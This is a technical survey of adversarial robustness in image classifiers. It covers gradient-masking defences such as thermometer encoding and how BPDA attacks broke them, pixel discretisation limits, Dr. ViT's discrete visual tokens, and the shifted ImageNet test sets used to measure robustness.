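Buckman et al. reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack then known that had full access to the model, compared with a previous best of 50.00%. Because the yes-or-no comparisons provide no useful gradient, they designed an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent, which searches over the codes instead. They also used this attack for adversarial training. The 79.16% result came from combining the encoding with that training, and the encoding alone gave 50%.

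Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the same defence by replacing the comparisons with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating gradients. On the forward pass they used the real encoding, so the loss was the model's true loss. On the backward pass they used the ramp

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

Rounding each entry of the ramp up to a whole number gives the thermometer code. For the value 0.66, the sixth entry is 0.06, which rounds up to 1, and the seventh is 0. Unlike the code, the ramp has a slope of 1 wherever $x$ lies above the level, so some gradient reaches the pixels.

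Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The straight-through estimator is a special case of it, and was enough to defeat colour-depth reduction. Because the approximate gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps. The attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective when they used the ramp on both passes instead of keeping the real encoding on the forward pass.

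At a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, the new attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding alone from the reported 50% to 0%. At half that radius, accuracy was 1%, no better than that of an ordinary network. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from the reported 80% to 30%.

Athalye and colleagues had reproduced the 80% with the original attack, so the mistake was to treat that attack as strong enough. A model adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, without any encoding, scored 47% at the same radius, more than the combined defence. Athalye and colleagues attribute this difference to the combined defence's training, in which the model learned to resist the weaker attack and could not adapt to the stronger one.

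Later work supports the lower figures. *Pixel to Binary Embedding Towards Robustness for CNNs* (2022) reimplemented thermometer encoding and tested it with Buckman et al.'s own type of attack, using a setting chosen to make the attack converge. Under this attack, the adversarially trained version misclassified 51.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, far more than the original results implied.

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) got around the encoding without knowing it was there. They fed the protected model images with various amounts of random noise and recorded its raw class scores. They then trained an ordinary, differentiable network to produce the same scores and attacked that network instead. The resulting small perturbations also fooled the protected model. The attack needed only the protected model's scores, not its parameters or gradients, so hiding the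 gradients offers little security even when the defence stays secret.

### When the gradient is missing

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as occurring when a network's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples. The harmful perturbations still exist, but the usual search does not find them. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design.

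*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) describes colour-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values, as a staircase function. Its output is flat between steps, so it lacks a useful gradient, as does a codebook lookup. For example, a classifier might round a single pixel to 0 or 1 and answer "night" or "day" accordingly. At a pixel value of 0.49 the gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent never moves the pixel, even though raising it by 0.01 would change the answer.

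There was a sign of this in Buckman et al.'s own results. They also tested their model on transferred attacks, which are perturbations made against one network and then tried on another. Images designed to fool a standard adversarially trained model cut the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full access to the thermometer model, left it at 80%.

A competent direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack, because an attacker with full access can always build a second network, craft the perturbation there and apply it to the original model. If transferred images do more damage, the direct search must have missed perturbations that were available. The transfer test also showed that the model's robust accuracy at that radius was at most 67%, before anyone had written a better attack.

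Athalye and colleagues list other signs that an attack is failing. A one-step attack may do more damage than an iterative one, or random sampling may find harmful images where gradient search finds none. Enlarging the radius should also help the attacker greatly, and an attack with no limit should reach 100% success because it can replace the whole image. These tests can expose a bad evaluation, but a defence that passes them may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues therefore also ask for an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of the finished defence.

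*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven, including thermometer encoding, relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

### Why rounding works on digits and fails on photographs

The new attacks broke particular defences but did not explain why rounding helps on some images and hardly at all on others. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied this with a BPDA attack of their own. On the backward pass they replaced each rounded value with a weighted average of all the available shades $c_1,\dots,c_k$:

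$$g(x)=\frac{\sum_t c_t\,e^{-\alpha\lvert x-c_t\rvert}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha\lvert x-c_t\rvert}}.$$

The nearest shade has the largest weight, and as $\alpha$ grows the average approaches ordinary rounding. The table gives some of their results for existing classifiers with rounding added as a first step. With 256 shades, pixel values are rounded no further than they already are in the image file.

| Dataset and classifier | Radius | Shades per channel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
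|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 256 | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 256 | 98.4% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 2 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 256 | 87.3% | 45.5% |
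| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 8 | 86.5% | 46.8% |

On MNIST, rounding pixels to two shades lets a classifier with no other defence withstand large perturbations most of the time. On CIFAR-10, rounding helps an ordinary classifier only a little and greatly reduces its clean accuracy. Retraining on the rounded images works better. With two shades, a retrained model reached 80.4% clean accuracy and 46.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255, up from 4.2%. But adversarial training without rounding achieves about the same robustness against perturbations four times as large, with higher clean accuracy.

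Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pixel values are distributed. Most MNIST pixels are black or nearly white, so few lie close to the boundary at 0.5. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about four million distinct colours that form no clearly separate clusters, so many pixels will lie close to a boundary wherever the boundaries are placed.

Evenly spaced shades don't reflect this distribution, so the team also tried choosing colours from the data. One method picks the most common colour in the training images, removes every colour within a set distance of it, and repeats. This produces a codebook much like a tokeniser's, but with colours instead of feature vectors. With 300 colours, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier kept 91.3% clean accuracy but only 7.6% under attack at 2/255. A second method, which picks colours that keep the total distance to the pixels small, did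 little better, with 92.7% clean accuracy and 8.6% under attack.

Any codebook has to trade detail against stability, and such data make that trade-off harder. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images whose correct label alternates between two classes in narrow bands of brightness. If there were 100 bands, each entry in a ten-entry codebook would cover about ten of them, from both classes, so no classifier could do much better than guessing. A hundred entries would allow perfect accuracy, but then a change of 0.01 in brightness could always move the pixel into a neighbouring band.

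To apply the idea to whole images, they treat all images that become identical after rounding as one equivalence class. If $C_i$ is the set of entries that pixel $i$ can reach within the radius, an attacker can reach

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\lvert C_i\rvert$$

different classes for an image of $d$ pixels. In the median MNIST image, only about 47 of the 784 pixels can change shade, which makes $2^{47}$ classes (the paper prints just the exponent, 47). For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 colours the number is about $300^{276}$, which has 684 digits.

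They argue that an ordinary classifier mislabels some points very close to almost every image. Rounding coarse enough to merge all of these points with the original would also merge images that need different labels. To keep accuracy high, the defender has to leave many groups of merged images within the attacker's reach, and the classifier probably mislabels at least one of them.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that rounding must fail, because we can't tell from the number of classes how many of them the classifier gets wrong. The MNIST classifiers do well even with $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) reachable classes, and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models keep almost half their accuracy despite a vast number of them. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that rounding is unlikely to rescue classifiers that have poor robustness to begin with, except on the simplest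 data.

Rounding can give a guarantee when few pixels can change. Chen and colleagues listed every rounded image that an attacker could reach from a given MNIST digit and checked the classifier's answer for each. This certified 96.4% of the test images at a radius of 0.1, so no attack within that radius can succeed on them, whatever gradients it uses. The best earlier certificate they cite covered 94.2%. At a radius of 0.3 their method certified only 4.3%, mostly because the lists became too long to check. A step without a gradient can therefore be a real defence, but the evidence for it has to come from a proof or from an attack that can get past the missing gradient.

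### From colours to patches

A learned codebook rounds the features of whole patches instead of single colours. Chen and colleagues expect their argument to extend to defences that work on patches. However, an encoder can in principle learn to place its outputs in well-separated clusters, and the commitment loss pushes in that direction, whereas pixel rounding has to work with the colours in photographs, which have no convenient gaps between them. VQGAN's tokens are unstable under faint random noise, which suggests that standard training doesn't achieve this separation. A certificate like the one for MNIST would also require a bound on the encoder's sensitivity.

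Choosing the nearest codebook entry is still a step function, so a standard gradient attack can fail against discrete tokens for the same reason that it failed against thermometer codes. A credible test has to use the real tokeniser in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation, such as the straight-through estimator, in the backward pass. It also has to check that transferred attacks do no more damage than this direct attack.

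## How does a vision transformer take in discrete tokens?

Dr. ViT, which Mao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2022, changes only the input layer of a vision transformer. It feeds in each patch's pixel token alongside the codebook vector for the patch's discrete token.

### The diagnosis behind the design

Mao and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, not to stop attackers. Self-attention can relate distant parts of an image, so a vision transformer could in principle recognise objects by their overall shape. Mao and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet still relied on local texture, and suspected that pixel tokens were the cause. A pixel token holds so much detail that the network can reduce its training loss using clues from individual patches, without learning how the patches fit together. A discrete token holds far less detail, so the network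 should have to compare patches.

This argument doesn't require the tokens to stay the same under faint noise, because a token that changes can still be too vague to identify an object by itself. The tokens are vague about the label mainly because the tokeniser learns without labels. The small codebook doesn't guarantee this vagueness, since its 1,024 entries would be enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own token.

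Later evidence casts doubt on the word "texture". The usual test for texture bias, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows a network the shape of one object covered in the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that these images also spread the texture over the background and include pieces of the second object's outline. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away fine texture, a vision transformer kept 92% of its original accuracy and people kept 98%. When they cut the images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts, the transformer kept 64% and people kept 76%.

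Most of the photographs were ones that another network had classified with high confidence, and smoothing doesn't remove all texture, so the test may understate how much texture matters on harder images. Still, the test suggests that the network relied more on small shapes than on surface patterns. Mao and colleagues' explanation could still hold in that case, because a pixel token records small edges and corners as faithfully as it records fur.

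### The modified input

Write $V$ for the codebook, $z^i$ for the index that the tokeniser gives patch $i$, and $V_{z^i}$ for the codebook vector with that index. Dr. ViT replaces the ordinary input sequence with

$$h_0=[x_{\text{class}};\; f(V_{z^1},\,x^1E);\; \dots;\; f(V_{z^N},\,x^NE)]+E_{\text{pos}}.$$

As before, $x^iE$ is the pixel token, $x_{\text{class}}$ the class token and $E_{\text{pos}}$ the position embedding. The function $f$ combines the two vectors for a patch into one. In the standard version, it places them end to end.

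For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a transformer of the ViT-Base size, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut the image into patches | 196 patches of 768 numbers |
| Project each patch to a pixel token | 196 vectors of length 32 |
| Run the tokeniser's encoder on the image | a 14 by 14 grid of vectors of length 256 |
| Find the nearest of 1,024 codebook entries | 196 indices |
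| Look up the indices in the codebook | 196 vectors of length 256 |
| Join the two vectors for each patch | 196 vectors of length 288 |
| Fill up with zeros to the transformer's width | 196 vectors of length 768 |
| Add the class token and position embeddings | 197 vectors of length 768 |

The encoder comes from VQGAN. Esser and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network that halves the side length of the image four times, from 224 to 14, and then applies an attention layer that draws on the whole image. Mao and colleagues' equation for the encoder takes a single patch, but their pseudocode gives it whole images, so a discrete token in Dr. ViT can also depend on pixels outside its patch.

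The pixel token is much shorter than in an ordinary ViT-Base, where it has length 768, so its projection matrix has 24,576 weights instead of 589,824. The codebook vector has eight times as many coordinates as the pixel token, but it doesn't necessarily have eight times the influence, because the transformer learns how much weight to give each coordinate.

### Two stages of training

Mao and colleagues first train the tokeniser to rebuild images, using the training photographs without their labels. They then train the transformer to classify. They call this second stage "finetuning", although the transformer starts from random weights. Only the codebook vectors carry over from the first stage and continue to learn.

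In the pseudocode, the encoder returns each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the chosen index. A stop-gradient follows, which prevents the classification loss from adjusting the encoder. The next line multiplies the list by the codebook to select one row. This multiplication is differentiable with respect to the codebook, so the loss can adjust the rows that an image uses, at most 196 of the 1,024.

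Mao and colleagues stop the gradient there because of the straight-through estimator, which would give the encoder only a biased approximation to learn from.

Freezing the encoder also freezes the quantisation cells, so training the classifier makes the tokens no more stable than VQGAN's were. Training can still change how much damage a switch from one token to another does. When an embedding crosses a cell boundary, the original codebook vectors on either side are at most twice the rounding error apart, but this limit no longer applies once training moves the vectors. It might pull two neighbouring entries together if they mean the same thing for the label, or push them apart if they don't. The classification loss has no term that directly rewards keeping neighbouring entries close.

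The stop-gradient also affects testing, because an attack that uses Dr. ViT's training code unchanged gets a gradient only through the pixel tokens. The discrete-only model has no pixel tokens, so the gradient is exactly zero, and the attack fails for the same reason that early attacks on thermometer encoding did.

### The likelihood bound

Mao and colleagues justify the two stages with one formula. Let $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ be the encoder, $p_\theta(x\mid z)$ the decoder that rebuilds the image, and $p_\psi(y\mid x,z)$ the transformer that predicts the label $y$. The logarithm of the joint probability of an image and its label is at least

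$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]+\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[\log p_\psi(y\mid x,z)]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder can rebuild the image from the tokens. The second measures how well the transformer predicts the label. The third measures how far the encoder's choice of tokens differs from a prior distribution $p(z)$, which Mao and colleagues take to be uniform.

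The first stage has no classifier, so every label is treated as equally likely and the second term is constant. The third term is also constant because the encoder always puts all its probability on one sequence of tokens. With 196 tokens of 10 bits each, this term equals 1,960 bits for every image. Only the reconstruction term remains. In the second stage, the encoder and decoder are fixed, so the first and third terms are constant. Maximising the second term, $\log p_\psi(y\mid x,z)$, is the same as minimising the usual cross-entropy loss for classification.

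The formula fits a VQ-VAE better than the tokeniser in Dr. ViT, because VQGAN's perceptual loss and discriminator don't measure the likelihood of the pixels. The bound therefore motivates the procedure but doesn't describe it exactly, and it doesn't cover perturbed images.

### Four ways to combine the vectors

Mao and colleagues compared four choices of $f$: addition, concatenation, gating and cross-attention. Concatenation, the simplest in their view, worked best.

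Addition sums the codebook vector and the pixel token coordinate by coordinate, so they must have the same length, and they share the same space. Gating multiplies coordinates by learned factors that depend on the input, so the network can strengthen or weaken a source of information. Cross-attention forms queries from one set of vectors, and keys and values from the other, so a patch can gather information from many positions before the main transformer begins.

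One likely reason for concatenation's success is that it commits the network to very little. When a linear layer receives two vectors $a$ and $b$ end to end, it computes

$$[a,b]\begin{bmatrix}W_1\\W_2\end{bmatrix}=aW_1+bW_2.$$

The layer can therefore learn a separate matrix for each source and add the results, and a small $W_2$ gives the pixels little influence. Simple addition is the special case in which the two matrices are equal.

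### VQ-VAE or VQGAN

Mao and colleagues use VQGAN for their main results and include a plain VQ-VAE for reference. The two tokenisers round vectors the same way, but VQGAN's losses put more weight on a realistic copy than an exact one, so its decoder can add plausible texture that wasn't in the original image.

Pictures decoded from Dr. ViT's tokens keep the outline of the object and the general scene, but the decoder makes up fine detail, such as a cat's eye or the lettering in a photograph. This suits a model meant to depend less on local detail.

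Esser and colleagues used the FID score (lower is better) to measure how realistic ImageNet photographs look after being rebuilt from tokens. VQGAN scored 7.94 with 1,024 codebook entries and a 16 by 16 grid. The tokeniser of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which was trained without the perceptual loss or the discriminator, scored 32.01 despite having 8,192 entries and four times as many tokens per image. But a copy can get a good FID score with realistic texture that wasn't in the original, so a better-looking copy isn't necessarily a better input for a classifier. VQGAN's tokens were also the least stable under noise in Geng and colleagues' comparison.

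### What the extra encoder costs

The tokeniser's encoder adds 23.7 million parameters to the ViT-Base transformer's 86 million, an increase of about 28%. Classification doesn't need the decoder, so it adds no computation.

The encoder probably adds more computing than its parameter count suggests. It is a convolutional network, so it uses the same weights at every position, and its first layers work at full resolution, with 50,176 positions, whereas the transformer applies its weights to only 197 vectors. Training saves some computing because it needs no gradients through the encoder. But random augmentation changes each photograph every time it is used, so the encoder has to process it again.

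### The pixel path stays open

Suppose that a perturbation leaves every discrete token unchanged. The input to an ordinary Dr. ViT still changes. If $\delta^i$ is the change to patch $i$, the vector for that patch moves by

$$[\,0,\;\delta^iE,\;0\,],$$

where the first zero stands for the 256 codebook coordinates and the last for the padding. The input as a whole therefore cannot be invariant, however stable the tokens are.

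The narrow pixel token blocks some changes. It has only 32 coordinates for 768 pixel values, so at least 736 independent directions of change don't affect it. If noise is equally strong in all directions, on average only 1/24 of its squared length, or about a fifth of its length, falls in directions that affect the token. But an attacker can aim for those directions. Each coordinate is still a weighted sum of 768 pixel values, so with weights of the same size, an attacker can move it as far as in an ordinary vision transformer.

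The change soon spreads beyond the 32 coordinates. Before the first attention layer, the transformer normalises each patch's vector by subtracting the mean of all 768 coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Moving the pixel coordinates shifts both figures, so the codebook coordinates change slightly too. Attention then spreads the change to other patches. The network might learn to give the pixels little weight, but the loss doesn't require it.

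Mao and colleagues keep the pixels as an input alongside the discrete tokens because the tokens can miss local detail, especially in small objects. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their ViT-Small model scores 77.0% with both inputs and 72.4% with discrete tokens alone. The gap is much smaller for ViT-Base, at 79.5% against 78.7%. The discrete-only model is the fairer test of whether rounding protects a classifier, because it does not receive the pixels directly. It also does better than the combined model on several shifted test sets.

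### BEiT uses tokens as targets

Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, had already paired a vision transformer with discrete tokens, but at the other end of the network. Their transformer reads ordinary pixel tokens. During pretraining, they hide about 40% of an image's 196 patches in blocks and train the transformer to predict the discrete tokens of the missing patches. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x^M$ the image with those patches hidden, the network maximises

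$$\sum_{i\in M}\log p(z_i\mid x^M).$$

The tokens come from DALL-E's tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of 8,192. After pretraining, Bao and colleagues train the network on labelled images using pixels alone. The finished classifier has no tokeniser, so it avoids Dr. ViT's extra computation but has no rounding step between an attacker's image and the transformer.

Bao et al. and Mao et al. both worry that pixels lead a network to focus on fine local detail. Bao et al. do not train the network to reconstruct that detail, but they deliberately keep raw pixels as input. Mao et al. object that the network can still learn fragile pixel patterns when it is trained on labels. Their objection is reasonable, although pretraining could also teach the network tendencies that persist after training on labels.

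Bao and colleagues point to iGPT, an earlier transformer that already took clustered image tokens as input and predicted them. Esser and colleagues reproduce its approach by sorting colours into 512 clusters. These clusters are similar to the colour codebooks that Chen and colleagues tested as a defence.

### Models that read images only as tokens

Several later multimodal models have no separate pixel path. Their developers mostly wanted text and images to share one format, not to resist perturbations, but these models come closer than the standard Dr. ViT to meeting the assumptions of the invariance argument.

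Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues (2025) built FuseLIP to match images with text. It turns each image into 128 TiTok tokens, which a single transformer reads together with the text tokens. The tokeniser stays frozen, as in Dr. ViT, but takes up a larger share of the model than it does there. It has 25.9 million parameters in the small version, compared with 42.1 million in the rest of the model, and 86.6 million in the larger version, compared with 65.6 million.

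Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, give each patch 16 indices, each from a separate codebook. Only the indices reach the language model, which learns its own vectors for them. The resulting model is competitive with Qwen3-VL, a strong model with continuous image input, even at reading small text, so discrete-only input no longer has to mean a large loss of ability. But each patch now has 16 indices that a perturbation could change, and the tokeniser computes them from the features of its own vision transformer, which reads continuous pixels.

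The language model in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) receives one of 131,072 codes for every block of 16 by 16 pixels. The team converts its training images once and reuses the tokens, so no image encoder runs while the language model trains. When they considered speeding up the conversion with bf16, a number format that keeps only about two to three significant digits, they found that it would change 7% of the codes. Although the pixels were identical, rounding errors in the encoder's arithmetic pushed those embeddings into different cells.

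## How much do discrete tokens help on shifted test sets, and what do those tests measure?

Adding discrete tokens to a vision transformer clearly improves its accuracy on drawings, paintings and corrupted photographs, but helps much less on new photographs of everyday objects. The evidence comes from seven test sets on which Mao and colleagues compared Dr. ViT with an ordinary transformer trained the same way. Six of the sets contain no small perturbations, so they can't show whether tokens absorb them. The seventh contains random corruptions, a few of which are close to small perturbations.

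### Drawings, paintings and borrowed textures

ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected such images for a test set called ImageNet-R (for "renditions"). They searched mainly on Flickr, combining object names with words such as "cartoon", "origami" or "tattoo". Crowd workers and then graduate students removed the wrong results. The final set has 30,000 images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

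ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but in only one style, black-and-white sketches. For *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) collected about 50,000 sketches, to match the size of the standard ImageNet test set. They wanted to test networks on images without the colours and textures that networks tend to rely on.

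In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by altering existing photographs with style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one image with the textures of another. The textures come from 79,434 paintings, and the correct label is still the object in the photograph. In a related experiment, they applied the texture of elephant skin to an image of a cat, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified the result as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

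### New photographs

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Networks still scored 11 to 14 points lower on these images than on the original ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of this drop to biases in how the new images were chosen, and puts the corrected drop at 3.6 points.

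ObjectNet changes how objects are photographed. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers used crowdsourcing and controlled the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. Mao and colleagues use the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that an earlier network, ResNet-50, misclassified. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but the photographs are unedited, so they contain no adversarial perturbations. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the set by downloading many images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then deleting every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the right class more than 15% confidence.

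The filter also makes scores on ImageNet-A hard to interpret. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al.) found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores rise very quickly as networks become more accurate than ResNet-50. The paper concludes that a set filtered this way is not necessarily a harder shift, since it may mostly be hard for networks like the one used to filter it.

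### Corrupted photographs and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, each at five levels of severity. Three kinds are noise, four are blur, and four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four are elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression and contrast changes.

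Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c.$$

In a smaller benchmark with only two corruptions, fog and noise, a network's error rates under fog might be 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% at the five severities. These add up to 150. If AlexNet's add up to 300, the network's corruption error for fog is 150/300 × 100 = 50. If the sums under noise are 240 and 400, its corruption error for noise is 60. The mCE is the mean of the two, 55, although the network misclassified only 39% of the images. AlexNet always scores 100, and a network that does worse than AlexNet can score above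 100.

Comparing mCE figures across papers requires some caution. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research teams have processed the images in slightly different ways. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) drops the division by AlexNet's error rates and reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions.

### Dr. ViT's scores

The table compares the standard Dr. ViT, which receives both discrete and pixel tokens, with a plain ViT-Base. The first pair was trained on ImageNet alone. The second pair was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet at a higher resolution of 384 by 384 pixels. All figures except those for ImageNet-C are percentages of correct answers.

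| Test set | ViT-B | Dr. ViT | ViT-B, 21K | Dr. ViT, 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73 | 79.48 | 84.20 | 84.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.15 | 44.77 | 51.23 | 54.64 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.39 | 19.38 | 13.59 | 18.05 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.60 | 34.59 | 37.83 | 41.91 |
| ObjectNet | 28.71 | 30.55 | 44.30 | 44.61 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.34 | 68.05 | 74.54 | 75.17 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.92 | 17.20 | 46.59 | 44.97 |
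| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 53.51 | 46.22 | 49.62 | 38.74 |

Without the extra pretraining, Dr. ViT does better than the baseline on every set. With it, Dr. ViT is 1.6 points less accurate than the baseline on ImageNet-A, although Mao and colleagues write that their model improves on the baseline across all the robustness benchmarks. A 512 by 512 pixel version reaches 52.64% on ImageNet-A, but they report no plain transformer at that resolution for comparison.

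The improvement of "up to 12%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points and refers to the discrete-only model on Stylized-ImageNet, where accuracy rises from 10.39% to 22.19%. The largest accuracy gain in the table for the combined ViT-B model is 9.0 points. Both gains are large relative to the low starting accuracy, but even the better model mislabels almost four in five of these images.

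Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, the 95% margin on a difference is about 1.2 points for ImageNet-A and 1.3 for ImageNet-V2. Without extra pretraining, the gains on these sets are 0.3 and 0.7 points. The 1.6-point fall on ImageNet-A after pretraining is about equal to its margin. The true margins are probably narrower because both models were tested on the same images. However, these margins don't include variation between training runs.

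Adding parameters and convolutional layers is not enough by itself to produce Dr. ViT's gain. Its encoder brings Dr. ViT to about 110 million parameters. Mao and colleagues also trained a 111-million-parameter hybrid in which a ResNet-50 processes the image before the transformer does. The hybrid scored 33.03% on ImageNet-R and had an mCE of 69.61, both worse than the plain ViT-B.

More training data seems to provide some of the same benefit as discrete tokens. The fairest test of this compares the gains from tokens with and without ImageNet-21K at a fixed resolution of 384 by 384 pixels.

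| Test set | Gain, ImageNet only | Gain, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| ObjectNet | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| ImageNet-C (fall in mCE) | 12.7 | 10.9 |

Every gain is smaller with the pretrained model. The comparison is imperfect because the tokeniser also changed, to one with a codebook of 8,192 entries learned from ImageNet-21K. But the larger codebook and the tokeniser's more varied training images should, if anything, have helped Dr. ViT.

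### How much of the gain does ordinary accuracy explain?

A network that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on shifted ones too, even without any special robustness. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 had a much lower mean corruption error (mCE) than AlexNet, at 76.7 against 100. But when they subtracted each network's errors on undamaged images, they found that the corruptions had increased ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's.

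Taori and colleagues turned this into a general measure, effective robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them trained in the standard way with no attempt at robustness. For each shifted set they fitted a line through the standard models that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. If $\beta$ is that prediction, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

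A standard model should have a $\rho$ near zero. The line is straight only when each accuracy $a$ is plotted as its logit, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On ImageNet-V2 the fit is almost perfect.

High effective robustness isn't always useful. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255. The gap between its accuracy on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R was 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for the normal ResNet-50. The gap narrowed only because accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes fell further, from 92.1% to 74.9%, than accuracy on ImageNet-R, which fell from 36.1% to 31.4%. Taori and colleagues therefore also check relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set. Dr. ViT passes this check on all seven sets when trained on ImageNet alone.

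We can roughly estimate effective robustness by drawing the line through Mao and colleagues' own plain transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Base. On the logit scale, ViT-Base is 0.199 above ViT-Small on ImageNet and 0.163 above it on ImageNet-R, so the slope is about 0.82. Dr. ViT is 0.045 above ViT-Base on ImageNet, so the line predicts that it will be 0.037 above ViT-Base on ImageNet-R, which corresponds to an accuracy of 39.0%. Dr. ViT scores 44.77%, which is 5.7 points higher.

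| Test set | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy | Dr. ViT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 39.0 | 44.77 | +5.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.4 | 19.38 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.9 | 34.59 | +4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 29.7 | 30.55 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 68.3 | 68.05 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.8 | 17.20 | −1.6 |

For ImageNet-C, a straight line through the same two models predicts an mCE of 51.7, and Dr. ViT's is 5.5 points better.

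A line drawn through only two models is crude, and Taori and colleagues also restrict the ordinary test set to the classes in the shifted set, which can't be done with the published scores. But the line hardly matters, because Dr. ViT gains so little on ImageNet that doubling the slope would raise no prediction in the table by more than about two points. The small version of Dr. ViT shows the same pattern, scoring 2.8 to 3.8 points more than predicted on the three sets with altered styles and no more than predicted on the three sets of new photographs.

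So the tokens provide additional robustness to changes of style and to corruption. On new photographs, the ImageNet-only model at 224 by 224 pixels does about as well as other transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy. The higher-resolution model gained 3.7 points on ObjectNet and 3.2 on ImageNet-A, but only 0.2 on ImageNet. Those gains disappeared or reversed with ImageNet-21K, so it's hard to say how much weight to give them.

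### Tokens against data augmentation

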